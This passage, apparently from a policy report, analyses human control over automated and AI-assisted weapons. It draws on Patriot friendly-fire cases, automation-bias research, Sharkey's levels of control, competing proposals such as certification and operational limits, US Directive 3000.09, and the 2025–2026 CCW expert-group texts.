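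### How the Army came to trust Patriot

Hawley traced Patriot's automatic mode to Safeguard, an American defence against nuclear missiles briefly in service in the 1970s. Safeguard would have operated at the edge of space, where there was less to confuse it, and in a nuclear war, when commanders would accept enormous risks. Patriot works at lower altitudes, among friendly and civilian aircraft. Hawley called Patriot's rules "brittle", meaning they could not reliably handle unusual or ambiguous situations. When the Army introduced Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use automatic mode.

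That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, when crews used the mode against Iraqi Scud missiles, which came too fast for people to handle each step. Patriot shot down no friendly aircraft, though there were anecdotal reports of near misses. The Army came home confident in the system, then reduced the experience and training of its crews. In a briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the Army acknowledged that officers had spent 12 years training mainly against ballistic missiles. Some of the skills they needed to track everything in the air had "atrophied", much as Lisanne Bainbridge had predicted for people who supervise automation.

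Hawley had warned the Army about automatic mode in 1992 and written a paper on the research, but he did not publish the paper at the time. After the shootdowns, a technical specialist on the Army's investigation told him that the paper had predicted everything that happened. This is Hawley's own account of his forecast's success, and general warnings about inattentive operators will fit many accidents. He admits that his field is much better at predicting what kinds of errors will happen than when or how often they will happen.

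The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, reached similar conclusions about Patriot's performance in the war. It judged the missile defence a substantial success. Patriots engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, and definitely or probably stopped every one. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties over the same 30 days, more than 4,000 for each enemy missile.

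With so many friendly aircraft in the air, even a very low error rate is dangerous. If the system had mistaken one friendly sortie in 10,000 for a missile, it would have raised about four false alarms, compared with nine real ones. A crew that fired at every alarm would have been wrong almost a third of the time. By Hawley's count, two of Patriot's 11 engagements in the war hit friendly aircraft. Patriot could therefore identify nearly every aircraft correctly and still be wrong in almost one engagement out of five. Crews needed to know how often its engagements were wrong, but from everyday use they would have learned something closer to its accuracy across all aircraft.

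The Board found that the encrypted form of IFF had performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises. It also found that batteries could be "very much alone" because air-defence systems did not share information well. Patriot's largely automatic operation suited a heavy missile attack better than skies with many friendly aircraft. The Board recommended giving operators more oversight and control, supported by new software, displays and training.

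Hawley is less confident that people can do this job. The general who asked him to investigate the shootdowns described the operator's work as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley argues that an automated weapon with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automatic, and he is no longer sure what adequate training would be. For about 20 years, American policy had required "positive human control" of such systems without clearly defining it. In his experience, developers and commanders were often satisfied if somebody was sitting at the console.

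The Army began to teach crews that Patriot could be wrong and how to question its classifications, and it increased oversight of decisions to fire. The Air Force took away the batteries' authority to engage on their own, even in self-defence. But Hawley reported in 2017 that training was not much longer and that crews still moved on before they were truly proficient. Similar errors still occurred in tests of new software, especially when events departed from the script. He still supports a high degree of automation against a mass missile attack, which would overwhelm people who tried to approve every shot.

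### Did human control shrink through practice?

International relations scholars Ingvild Bode and Tom Watts argue that accidents like these are part of a wider pattern. They catalogued automated features in 28 air-defence systems and studied four systems involved in shootdowns of civilian or friendly aircraft. At least 89 militaries use such systems, and diplomats tend to treat them as unproblematic because the systems operate under strict limits.

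Bode and Watts claim that human control over these weapons has become much less meaningful, although no government announced that it should. Each new feature took over part of the operator's work, until operators who had once actively controlled the weapon were mostly watching it. Militaries came to regard this reduced role as normal, which created an unspoken standard for how much human control is enough. If they are right, states could agree to a treaty requiring "meaningful human control" and then claim that an operator with ten seconds to decide and only a radar symbol to go on already provides it.

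The other two cases have gaps in the evidence. In 2014 a Buk missile fired from territory held by pro-Russian separatists destroyed Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 over eastern Ukraine, killing 298 people. The launcher seems to have been working without its usual command vehicle and separate radar, but nobody has established how automatically it was operating. In 2020 an Iranian Tor system shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 near Tehran, killing 176. Iran had just attacked American troops in Iraq and was expecting retaliation. The account of the operator's decision comes from a commander in the Iranian force responsible for the shootdown, who said the operator mistook the airliner for a cruise missile, could not reach his superiors and had about ten seconds to decide.

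The crews in both cases, like the one that shot down the Tornado, apparently had to decide without a full picture of the air traffic. This finding is useful because much of the laboratory research concerns people who had contrary evidence and did not look at it, whereas a crew that has lost its radio link may have no other evidence to check.

The broader claim is harder to establish. Bode and Watts chose cases in which something had gone wrong, so they can't show how often operators stop a mistaken attack. They also don't compare the same job before and after automation. The Vincennes case fits their argument least well, because the ship's crew had correct data and had to carry out several steps by hand.

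Patriot's history supports them better. The Army at first advised against using automatic mode, then came to rely on it after one apparently successful war. But this was partly a decision, because Hawley raised his objections with the people who developed the system and its training, and they ignored them. Armed forces can evidently reverse the trend after a sufficiently embarrassing accident, since commanders restricted Patriot's freedom to fire after the shootdowns, and the restrictions were still in place when Hawley wrote in 2017.

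Bode and Watts propose three conditions for meaningful control. Operators must understand how the system selects targets and where it is weak, understand the situation around them, and be able to scrutinise the machine's choices. The tactical director in the F/A-18 case did not meet the first condition, because he did not realise what his order would do. The Tornado's attackers did not meet the second, because they did not understand the situation around them. The crew of the Vincennes could have checked the altitude but did not do so amid the gunfight and the shouting.

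### AI and targets on the ground

Air-defence crews mostly react to objects that seem to be attacking them. Officers who use software to find targets on the ground usually have more time, at least in principle. In April 2024 the Israeli magazine *+972* and its Hebrew-language partner *Local Call* reported that the Israeli army was spending very little time on some of its targets in Gaza. Their report relied on interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers.

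The officers described an AI system called Lavender that marked people as suspected members of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad, up to 37,000 at one stage. One officer said he had spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to make sure that it was a man. The officers also said that the army knew the system was wrong in about 10% of cases. If the 37,000 and 10% figures are right, the system wrongly marked about 3,700 people, though not everyone it marked was attacked.

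The army denied using AI to identify militants or predict who was one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said analysts had to examine each target independently and verify that an attack would be lawful. The two sides agree that such a tool existed but disagree about what it did and how carefully people checked its output. The 20-second reviews remain an allegation by people who said they had taken part.

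Even if the allegation is true, it does not necessarily show automation bias. By the officers' account, the army had approved the use of Lavender's lists and did not require them to examine the underlying intelligence. Officers could have followed that procedure even if they distrusted the software, and Israeli personnel did tend toward distrust in the *Black Box Warfare* experiments. Checking whether the target is a man can catch one kind of mistake, but even an alert officer can't tell from that check whether the man is a fighter.

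The same gap affects any assessment of AI-assisted targeting in the 2026 strikes on Iran. An assurance that people approved every target would establish approval control, but not how long they spent on each one or whether they had any evidence from outside the software. The Vincennes investigators could answer some such questions because Aegis had recorded its radar data and many of the operators' button presses, though not those of the captain and his closest advisers.

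With some attack drones in Ukraine, the pilot selects a target on video, and software then keeps the drone on course even if jamming cuts the radio link. The pilot has made a real choice, perhaps with a clearer view of the target than any Patriot crew had. But if a civilian walks into the drone's path after the link is lost, the pilot can't see it or call off the attack.

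## How did the research become a proposal for weapons rules?

Between 2014 and 2018, Sharkey used findings about supervisors in cockpits and control rooms to develop a test for weapons. He divided human control into five levels and argued that the law should accept the first and perhaps the second. His judgments about the levels hardly changed in those years, but he added a good deal of psychological research to support them. That research supports some of his judgments much better than others, and other researchers have used the same findings to argue for different rules.

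### From a ban to five levels

In February 2014, three months before the first CCW meeting of experts on autonomous weapons, *Losing control of our humanity* (Sharkey and Brehm, 2014) urged states to ban such weapons in advance. Much of its case concerned the limits of target recognition. Sharkey and Brehm wrote that software could find a tank on a sandy plain but had great difficulty telling a tank from a truck among trees. Image recognition has improved greatly since then. But they also argued that even a machine that recognised targets better could not judge whether an attack was permissible, and that argument does not depend on the technology of 2014.

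They also found official promises too vague. The British government had said that its weapons would remain under human control, which could mean anything from choosing each target to programming a mission in advance. To make such promises more precise, they used supervisory control research to distinguish five levels of control. In *Staying in the loop*, Sharkey (2016) proposed using these levels instead of the terms "autonomous" and "semi-autonomous" for weapons. He wanted to combine the best of human and computer abilities, much as Fitts's group had in 1951, and to make it clearer who is responsible for an attack.

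In April 2018 he took the proposal to the GGE, in a working paper and in a speech for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), a group of academics and other experts that he chairs. In the speech, ICRAC (2018) distinguished "control by use", which covers what an operator must do during an attack, from "control by design", which requires that a weapon be unable to work without meaningful human control. Control by design is stricter. An army could not meet it by ordering Patriot crews to keep automatic mode off, because the system would still have the mode.

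### Four weaknesses of fast thinking

The working paper starts from a distinction between two types of reasoning. Automatic reasoning is fast and handles routine or practised tasks, such as riding a bicycle, while deliberative reasoning is slow and suits decisions that need thought, such as diplomatic ones. Sharkey took this account from *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011) by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who calls the two types System 1 and System 2. Automatic reasoning starts first, and people can override it only if they have attention and memory to spare, so stress or pressure to decide quickly can easily stop them from doing so. Sharkey's premise is that judging whether a target is lawful requires deliberation.

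Sharkey described four weaknesses of automatic reasoning. People reasoning this way suppress doubt, so something that might be a target looks like one. They invent causes and intentions, and may believe that men loading muckrakes onto a truck are loading rifles. They tend to accept a suggestion and then find evidence to confirm it, which Sharkey identifies with automation bias when the suggestion comes from a computer. They also build a story from the available evidence without considering what is missing. For example, a man firing a rifle may look hostile to someone who has not noticed the wolf hunting his goats.

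The wolf is a good example, but it depends as much on what the camera shows as on how the officer reasons. An officer whose screen shows only the man could deliberate for an hour and still not know about the wolf, so she needs a wider camera view as well as more time.

Sharkey's muckrakes example has a weak link to supervisory control research. He calls the error in the example "assimilation bias" and cites a 1987 paper by John Carroll and Mary Beth Rosson, who were writing about people learning to use computers. These learners misunderstood new software because they compared it with things they already knew.

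### The levels and the conditions

The table lists Sharkey's five levels and his verdicts, with the nearest equivalents from Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens's 2000 revision of the ten-level scale of automation.

| Sharkey's level | Nearest on the ten-level scale | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1. A person deliberates about a target before starting any attack | 1 | Ideal |
| 2. A program lists targets and a person chooses | 2–3 | Acceptable if the person really deliberates |
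| 3. A program selects a target and a person must approve | 4–5 | Unacceptable |
| 4. A program selects a target and a person has limited time for a veto | 6 | Unacceptable |
| 5. A program selects a target and attacks without a person | 7–10 | Unacceptable |

Level 3 is approval control and level 4 is veto control. He rejects approval control because he thinks it produces automation bias. He objects to veto control because a short deadline makes that bias worse and because the attack goes ahead if nobody intervenes. Under IHL, an attacker who is in doubt about whether a person is a civilian must treat that person as one. Veto control reverses this presumption, because an operator who is still in doubt when the time runs out has in effect allowed the attack. This legal argument is the best part of his case against veto control, and it would hold even if automation bias did not exist.

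Reducing ten levels to five removes some useful distinctions. Level 6 on the 1978 scale, which gave a person ample time to veto, has no obvious place on Sharkey's scale. His levels also cover only the choice of target and the decision to attack, so a person at level 1 could deliberate carefully over a radar track that software had wrongly labelled.

His five conditions for meaningful human control deal with some of these gaps. A commander or operator should:

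1. be fully aware of the context and situation in the target area when starting a specific attack;
2. be able to notice and react to changes since the attack was planned;
3. take an active part in thinking about the attack;
4. have enough time to deliberate about the target, the need for the attack and the harm it may cause; and
5. have a way to suspend or abort the attack quickly.

These conditions matter more than the levels in determining whether a decision is acceptable. The officer with the mislabelled track fails the first condition even though she is at level 1. If another officer met all five before approving a machine's nomination, it is hard to see why her decision should be unacceptable merely because the nomination came from a machine. Sharkey could answer that people who only have to approve a suggestion rarely think actively about it. That may be true, but it is a claim about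 human behaviour that experiments would have to establish.

The conditions are also stricter than the law on ordinary weapons. An artillery crew often fires at coordinates without seeing the target, and cannot recall a shell once it is fired. IHL requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify a target, but it does not require full awareness. Sharkey seems to have wavered on this point. In the speech, ICRAC said that similar conditions should "ideally" apply, whereas the working paper calls them necessary. The conditions make more sense as requirements for weapons that use software to select targets than for weapons in general.

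### What the interface would have to do

Sharkey's verdicts imply requirements for an operator interface, although he did not write a specification. He warned that people tend to accept the first target on a ranked list unless they have the time and attention to deliberate, so the software should not rank targets when they lack either. Sharkey and Brehm also wanted the operator to consider whether any of the suggested targets was permissible and to choose the one likely to cause the least harm to civilians. The screen would therefore need to show who might be nearby and include an option to reject every target. Even an unranked list isn't neutral, because one target has to appear first and the software has already left others out.

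The objection to veto control implies that doing nothing must never lead to an attack. If a countdown reaches zero, the system should cancel the attack. The same rule would apply if the screen froze, the radio link failed or the officer had to answer a phone call.

The last condition requires a working way to abort, which is of little use to an operator who can't see what is happening. Together with the second condition, it implies a live view of the target and a reliable link for as long as the operator could still prevent the harm. Attack drones that continue to a target after jamming cuts their link would not meet this requirement, even if a pilot had chosen the target carefully.

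Time to deliberate is the hardest requirement to turn into a rule, and Sharkey does not specify how long it should be. A state could require at least, say, five minutes for each target, but an officer who spent them looking at the same label and cropped photograph would gain no new evidence. To deal with the fourth weakness of automatic reasoning, the display would have to show what information is missing, for example that the latest picture of a building is six hours old and that nobody has checked since then whether people are inside.

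### Does the evidence rule out approval control?

In 2014 Sharkey and Brehm rejected approval control because, they said, experiments had shown that it causes automation bias, but they did not name any. The 2018 paper names one, Cummings's work on redirecting Tomahawk missiles. One experiment is too little evidence for such a broad conclusion, and the students in it chose among missiles, a task more like level 2 than level 3. If the result counts against anything on Sharkey's scale, it counts against the use of ranked lists at level 2, which he is willing to accept.

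The wider research, especially Skitka's flight simulator experiment, gives his worry better support. But to justify accepting level 2 and rejecting level 3, an experimenter would have to show officers the same targets as a list (level 2) and as single nominations (level 3), then compare the number of wrongful attacks. The experiments with pilots and students did not do this. The Israeli military personnel in the *Black Box Warfare* experiments, by contrast, tended to distrust the software.

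Sharkey also needs evidence about level 1, which he calls ideal. People who choose targets themselves make mistakes too, and the computer didn't contribute to the worst mistakes made by the crew of the USS Vincennes. He has good reason to be suspicious of approval control, but the experiments don't show that it is unacceptable in every case or that the alternative is always safer.

### Can experts trust their intuition?

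Sharkey relies on Kahneman's account of fast thinking, but Kahneman thought that some fast judgements were sound. In 2009 he published *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* with Gary Klein, a psychologist who had studied how experienced fire commanders make good decisions quickly. They had expected to disagree about intuition but largely agreed. They argued that an expert's intuition deserves trust if the work offers regular cues and the expert has had enough practice and feedback to learn them. Fire commanders get feedback quickly, for example when they see whether a floor holds. People who pick shares or forecast political events get much less reliable feedback. In both kinds of work, experts' confidence is a poor guide to whether their intuition is right.

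These conditions support Sharkey's argument in some weapons situations and not in others. A rocket follows a predictable path, and crews can practise on thousands of simulated ones, although simulations may leave out the friendly aircraft and stray signals that confuse a real system. The cues that suggest whether a man with a rifle is a fighter vary from one village to the next, and the officer who decides may never learn if she was right. Her quick judgement therefore deserves much less trust than an experienced rocket-defence operator's, however many targets she has reviewed.

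Other psychologists doubt that there are two types of reasoning. David Melnikoff and John Bargh argued in *The Mythical Number Two* (2018) that the supposed features of automatic thinking, such as being fast, unconscious and unintentional, often don't occur together. Arie Kruglanski and Gerd Gigerenzer had argued in 2011 that intuitive and deliberate judgements rely on the same kinds of rules. Jonathan Evans and Keith Stanovich defended a narrower version of the distinction in 2013, based on whether thinking needs working memory, the limited store in which people hold and manipulate information. In their version, the two types usually differ in speed but aren't defined by it.

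An officer who is slowed down might spend the extra minutes finding reasons for her first impression, although Sharkey's argument can give the impression that she would use a better kind of reasoning. Most of his practical advice still holds despite the criticism, because it only requires that haste and distraction cause people to miss contrary evidence. The complacency experiments support the point about distraction. But Skitka's written scenarios suggest that access to independent evidence may matter at least as much as time.

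### Is a biased reviewer better than none?

Approval can still be useful even if approval control causes automation bias. Suppose, as an invented example, that software nominates 1,000 targets and 100 of them are wrong. With no reviewer, all 100 wrong targets are attacked. An alert reviewer stops 60 of the wrong nominations, leaving 40 wrong attacks. A reviewer with automation bias stops only 20, leaving 80 wrong attacks, which is still fewer than with no reviewer.

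This advantage disappears if approval makes commanders more willing to use the software. Suppose they would let it attack 1,000 targets without review, but let it nominate 1,500 because a person approves each one. If one in ten is wrong in both cases, the biased reviewer lets through 120 of the 150 wrong nominations, compared with 100 wrong attacks without review. The number of wrong attacks would reach 100 at 1,250 nominations with the biased reviewer and at 2,500 with an alert one.

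Sharkey, however, wants people to choose the targets themselves. Suppose that officers working without nominations would have attacked far fewer targets, 30 of them wrongly. Banning approval control would then reduce wrong attacks from 80 to 30 if armed forces went back to having officers choose targets, but increase them to 100 if they removed the reviewer instead. A ban on both approval control and full autonomy would prevent that increase only where states obeyed it. The effect of the rule depends on what armed forces would do in place of approval, and no one can predict that from experiments on automation bias.

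### What about missile defences?

Several existing weapons operate under veto control or something close to full autonomy. Israel's Iron Dome, Germany's MANTIS and the American ship-mounted gun system Phalanx destroy incoming missiles, rockets or shells within seconds. Sharkey and Brehm acknowledged that operators can do little more than switch such systems on and off. The 2018 paper makes no exception for them. Taken literally, Sharkey's scale would therefore outlaw weapons that protect ships and towns and that few people consider unlawful.

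One answer is that his main reasons don't apply to these weapons. The presumption of civilian status protects people and civilian objects, and a mortar shell in flight is neither. Sharkey and Brehm pointed out that the systems intercept inanimate objects and added that armed forces had so far used them in uncluttered places without civilians. That last claim is hard to reconcile with Iron Dome, which defends populated areas, but the sky above a town may still contain little that the system could mistake for a rocket.

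Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems “Meaningful”?*, turned this answer into an explicit exception. They would allow veto control for purely defensive weapons that shield against shells and rockets. They accept that an operator may be unable to follow what the system is doing when an attack calls for a split-second response. They suggest a display that uses colour to show how closely each incoming object resembles a known projectile.

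The 2003 Patriot shootdowns show why an exception for all "defensive" weapons would be too broad. Patriot was defending people and bases when it destroyed two friendly aircraft. A safer exception would depend on what else could be in the air. A long-range missile system near an air corridor has far more opportunity to hit an airliner than a short-range gun that fires only at shell-sized objects in closed airspace.

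### Rules that depend on the situation

The exception for missile defences is part of a broader proposal by Amoroso and Tamburrini. Both belong to ICRAC and adopted Sharkey's levels with small changes, but they rejected a single standard for every weapon. They begin with the purposes of human control: preventing unlawful harm when a weapon malfunctions, ensuring that somebody is accountable, and leaving decisions about life and death to a moral agent. They then propose "if-then" rules, in which the "if" part describes what the weapon is for, where it will operate and how it works, and the "then" part sets the level of control it needs.

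By default, people would have to choose the targets, as at levels 1 and 2, but states could agree on exceptions. An operator's approval would be enough for a target that planners had already chosen, because the operator would only have to confirm that nothing important had changed. Approval could also be enough against enemy forces on the high seas or in a desert if no civilians were present. Weapons that loiter, swarm or use machine learning would tend to need the stricter levels because their behaviour is harder to predict.

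How an operator uses the British Brimstone missile can affect whether a person counts as choosing the targets. If the operator identifies a line of tanks and fires a salvo of missiles that divide the tanks among themselves, Amoroso and Tamburrini count this as level 1, since a person chose all the targets. If the operator only marks out an area and Brimstone searches it for tanks, they think the missile has made the choice. An earlier version of Brimstone could work only in the second way. This was incompatible with the British rules of engagement in Afghanistan, so in 2007 the Royal Air Force asked for a change that would let a person select the target with a laser.

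Rules of this kind fit the research better than a single list of verdicts does, because people's errors also depend on the task and the surroundings. But the exception for planned targets fits the research less well, because confirming that nothing has changed is a monitoring task, and people tend to miss rare changes when they expect none. There are also civilians in deserts and on the high seas, such as herders and refugees. And each exception would need international agreement, which gives any state that wants a looser rule another chance to bargain for one.

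### Limits that do not rely on the operator

SIPRI, a Swedish peace research institute, and the ICRC used the findings about poor supervision differently. In *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, Boulanin, Davison and colleagues (2020) conclude that in most situations a human supervisor can't be the only safeguard. They describe two other safeguards. One is to restrict the weapon itself, including its types of target, its area and its running time. The other is to control the surroundings, for example by keeping civilians out. These limits have to compensate where supervision is weak.

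Suppose a loitering munition may search 100 square kilometres for an hour. Its operator has to stay alert the whole time and understand whatever comes into view. Much less depends on her if the munition may search only one fenced-off square kilometre for two minutes. Such limits are a sensible use of the vigilance research because they reduce the attention operators need. However, limits that planners set in advance can also fail. Armed forces used fences and warning signs around minefields, but these did not protect civilians well enough, and in 1997 many states agreed to ban anti-personnel mines.

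Boulanin and colleagues also reused the first four of Sharkey's levels, but not his verdicts on them. They count a system at level 2 or 3 as remote-controlled if the operator deliberates about the target. If the operator approves the machine's choice without deliberating, they regard the system as an autonomous weapon "masquerading" as a remote-controlled one. This distinction is more convincing than rejecting all approval control, but it is harder to enforce, because an inspector can see whether a console has an approval button but not how carefully the operator thought before pressing it.

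They also cite a formula by Robin Murphy and Jennifer Burke, under which a team of robots needs one person for each vehicle, one for each payload (such as a camera or a weapon) and one safety officer. Four drones with one payload each would need nine people. In the fan-out experiments, one person often supervised four drones. The numbers differ partly because fan-out measures how many machines a person can keep working, while Murphy and Burke wanted enough people to notice when something went wrong.

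### What an interface cannot do

*Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Puscas, 2022), written for the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, examined the weapons' displays and controls. Puscas interviewed specialists, including Mica Endsley, and reviewed research on weapons and automated cars. She agrees that operators need an interface to monitor a weapon and to stop it, but she doubts that making it "clear" or "readily understandable" will be enough. Several of the specialists thought that a simple display may only hide a system's complexity from the operator. One said it is hard to make sense of a sudden event after a long quiet period, "no matter how good the interface is".

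Explanations of the software's reasoning can also cause trouble, because they take time to read and a persuasive one may discourage an officer from checking further. Puscas considers a display that gives an 87% probability that something is a legitimate target. The officer cannot learn from it whether 87% is enough, or what the other 13% might be. If the figure were accurate, 130 of every 1,000 targets with that score would not be legitimate. It is also unclear what the figure could mean, because engineers can test how often software correctly recognises a rocket launcher, but whether a target is legitimate also depends on the circumstances of the attack.

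The SIPRI–ICRC report by Boulanin and colleagues cites the Vincennes disaster as a case of people trusting a system too little, while Puscas cites it as a case of people trusting one too much. The inquiry's findings fit the report's description better, though neither description accounts for the crew's trust in one another.

### Certifying the weapon instead

Sharkey used Cummings's experiment to argue against approval control, but Cummings draws a very different conclusion from human error. In *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2019), she argued for "meaningful human certification" in place of meaningful human control. People make serious mistakes when they identify targets, especially under pressure, so adding a person to the decision does not guarantee a better one. She would require proof from rigorous tests that a weapon performs better than people would in similar circumstances.

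Her proposal addresses a question Sharkey leaves open, which is how well people do without the machine. It is most persuasive for targets with a known identity. Testers could present a weapon with thousands of recorded radar signals, some from enemy air defences and some from civilian ships, and count its mistakes. As a rule of thumb, if a system makes no mistakes in *n* independent trials, testers can be 95% confident that its true error rate is below 3/*n*. To show with that confidence that a weapon attacks the wrong radar less than once in 10,000 times, they would need about 30,000 trials without an error. Even then, the result would apply only to conditions like those in the tests, and changing the software could invalidate it.

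Certification does not address the objection that it is wrong for a machine to decide to kill, however accurate it is. It would also be much harder to apply to attacks near civilians, because testers have no set of correct answers for judgments of proportionality.

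## What do the rules say about operators and interfaces?

The United States has rules on what the operators of its weapons must be able to understand and do, but they don't specify how much human judgement is required. Under the CCW, states have discussed similar requirements and one draft named automation bias, but the report they adopted in September 2026 isn't a treaty and isn't binding. The European Union's AI Act is binding and also names automation bias, but it excludes military systems. All of these texts include ideas from research on supervisors, mostly about interfaces and training, but none guarantees an operator enough time to think about a target.

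### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The US Department of Defense issued Directive 3000.09, on autonomy in weapon systems, in 2012 and replaced it with a new version on 25 January 2023. Sari (2026) still cites the 2023 version. The directive's main standard is that designers must allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use ...". It does not define "appropriate". In 2018 the United States told the GGE that the word was flexible because no fixed level of judgement suits every situation.

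"Judgment" can also require less than "control" does. A commander who decides where and when to launch a loitering munition has exercised judgment, even if nobody can recall the munition afterwards.

The directive is more specific about interfaces, which must be readily understandable to trained operators, give feedback on the system's status and provide clear procedures for switching functions on and off. Better feedback about Patriot's automatic mode might have prevented the loss of the American F/A-18 in 2003. But an interface could meet all three requirements and still falsely show operators a missile, as Patriot's did before the loss of the British Tornado. The requirements concern the weapon's state and do not oblige designers to show separate evidence about the target.

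Developers must also test weapons realistically, and the armed services must train the people who use them. A weapon must complete its attacks within the time and area that the commander intended. If it cannot, it must stop the attack or prompt the operator for further input. This safeguard is useful because it doesn't depend on the operator noticing the problem.

The directive requires senior officials to approve most new autonomous weapons before development and again before use. It exempts some weapons that defend bases, ships and vehicles against sudden or overwhelming attacks, as long as an operator supervises them and they attack objects, not people. These weapons are under veto control, and they are used in situations where the operator has the least time to veto an attack. The directive does not mention automation bias.

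### The draft of December 2025

From 2024 the GGE worked on a rolling text prepared by its Dutch chair, Ambassador Robert in den Bosch. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the version of 18 December, includes several measures that human factors researchers would recognise. According to this draft, states should:

- take measures to prevent and mitigate automation bias "as much as possible";
- provide understandable interfaces;
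- train personnel to understand what the autonomous functions can and cannot do in the expected circumstances;
- limit the scale of an operation, including the types of target, its duration, its area and the number of engagements a weapon may undertake autonomously; and
- make sure that someone can deactivate the weapon in time, or that it can destroy or disable itself.

The draft prohibits using autonomous weapons that cannot comply with IHL, but its provisions on interfaces, training and bias are recommendations, worded with "should".

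The automation-bias clause is also short. It does not define the bias or provide a way to measure it, so a state could claim to have followed the clause after giving its operators one lecture. A separate clause covers "unintended bias", including bias in data sets. This is a fault in the software, which might mistake local farm trucks for rocket launchers because its training pictures included too few farm trucks. Automation bias leads an officer to accept the wrong label. Correcting the software does not necessarily correct automation bias, because people check a reliable aid less often.

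In its *Statement on Box V* (2026), Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, welcomed the draft's paragraph on interfaces, guidance and training. In comments on another part of the draft, it warned that realistic simulations can indicate how a weapon will behave only for simpler, deterministic weapons. That is a problem for the training clause too, because instructors can't teach operators a weapon's limits if testers haven't found them.

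The clause on deactivation lets states provide a self-destruct mechanism instead of a way to deactivate the weapon, because it joins the two with "and/or". A munition that nobody can deactivate but that destroys itself after an hour would therefore comply. The mechanism limits how long the munition can do harm, but an operator who sees a bus enter the target area after ten minutes would have no way to stop the munition.

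The automation-bias clause also covers different situations from most of the research behind it. The draft covers weapons that identify, select and engage targets without an operator intervening in those tasks. In most experiments on automation bias, people received advice and then made a decision, which is closer to approval control or using a decision-support system. Automation bias could still affect a commander who decides to launch an autonomous weapon or an operator who can veto its attacks. But the clause would not apply to an officer who approves names from a list like the one Lavender reportedly produced, although that job is much more like the tasks in the experiments.

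### What the final report left out

The GGE adopted its final report on 4 September 2026. *‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (Hankyoreh 21 (한겨레21), 2026) compared the report with the 5 June draft and found that many safeguards had been removed. The table adds the December draft to that comparison.

| Provision | December 2025 | June 2026 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability | Absent | Included | Absent |
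| Limit on the number of autonomous engagements | Included | Included | Absent |
| Ban on use if people cannot anticipate and limit the effects as IHL requires | Included | Included | Absent |
| Legal check on later changes to targeting functions | Included | Included | Absent |
| Main phrase on the human role | "Human judgement and control" | "Human judgement and control" | "Control and human judgement" |

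The requirements for predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability were revised and disputed during drafting. Acheson (2026), in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*, noted that the December draft lacked wording on predictability. Stop Killer Robots asked the chair to restore it, and he had done so by June. In September, Russia, India and Israel objected that terms such as "explainability" and "traceability" were unclear, Hankyoreh 21 reported. A delegate from the University of Nottingham offered definitions the next day. Traceability, for example, would mean recording and preserving a weapon's inputs, outputs and actions so that people could reconstruct them.

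Türkiye argued that absolute predictability was not a realistic standard for systems that learn, and Pakistan replied that nobody was asking for it. Pakistan had the better argument, since engineers can require a weapon to behave as expected within stated limits without claiming to foresee everything it will do. Losing traceability may matter as much as losing predictability, since the inquiry into the USS Vincennes relied heavily on the ship's computer records.

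Norway was among those who defended the limit on engagements. It said that requiring a new authorisation after a certain number of attacks was a practical way to keep a weapon's actions in line with the commander's intentions. Suppose a swarm can make 50 attacks and its software mistakes a common type of tractor for a missile launcher. If the swarm needs new authorisation after every five attacks, a person has a chance to discover the mistake before it hits more than five tractors. With the deletion, the text still limited the "scale of operation", as supporters of the change could point out, but that phrase does not oblige anyone to count attacks.

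A smaller change affected training. The December draft asked states to ensure that people understood a weapon's capabilities, limitations and likely effects. According to a United Nations transcript, in den Bosch said when presenting a revised draft on 3 September that understanding is difficult to ensure, so the text would instead ensure that these things "can be understood". The difference is considerable. The officer in the F/A-18 case, for example, could have understood what his order would do but did not.

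Accounts conflict on whether the final report dropped a clause against substantial changes to a weapon's targets or mission without human approval. Hankyoreh 21 reported that it did, but another United Nations transcript shows that on the last day, shortly before the adoption, Türkiye gave its interpretation of a paragraph on mission parameters. Delegates may have cut the paragraph that evening or kept a weaker version.

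It is harder to establish whether the clauses on automation bias and interfaces survived. On 3 September Armenia welcomed the revised draft's safeguards on "reliability and bias" without specifying which kind of bias. The next day Human Rights Watch (2026) urged delegates to keep the references to preventing and mitigating bias. After the adoption, in den Bosch summarised the report for the committee preparing the CCW's Review Conference, as recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. He mentioned measures to reduce risks over a weapon's life and measures on responsibility and accountability. Those two groups contained the automation-bias and interface clauses in the December draft, but he named neither clause. The deletions that Hankyoreh 21 described concern other provisions. These accounts are some evidence that both clauses survived, but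 they do not confirm it or show that the clauses kept their December wording.

Human Rights Watch still considered the result a sufficient basis for negotiations (*UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing*, 2026). Austria agreed but complained that a few delegations had proposed fundamental changes at the last minute.

### Which weapons does the report cover?

In November 2024 the GGE provisionally agreed to cover systems that could "identify and/or select, and engage" a target, according to the Congressional Research Service (2025). The final report covers combinations of weapons and other technology that can do all three without their operator intervening, and that can cause loss of life. In den Bosch put on record that what matters is a system's capability, whatever its designers intended. A Patriot battery has an automatic mode, so it could count as an autonomous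 weapon even while its crew is using approval control.

He also explained how weapons are classified when a person gives them a group of targets. Personnel who pick out a particular formation have determined the targets, but if they specify only a class of objects and the system chooses among them, the system is still an autonomous weapon. Amoroso and Tamburrini made much the same distinction for the Brimstone missile.

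EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), also by Sari, points out that in a network it may be impossible to say in advance which parts belong to the autonomous weapon. One sensor may detect a target, a separate program may analyse it and any of several weapons may attack it, and the combination can change from one attack to the next. The June draft covered technology "functionally integrated" with a weapon, whereas the final report only requires the parts to be "operating together". This could bring some decision-support software within the report's scope, but only when it works together with a weapon that can attack on its own.

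### "Control and human judgement"

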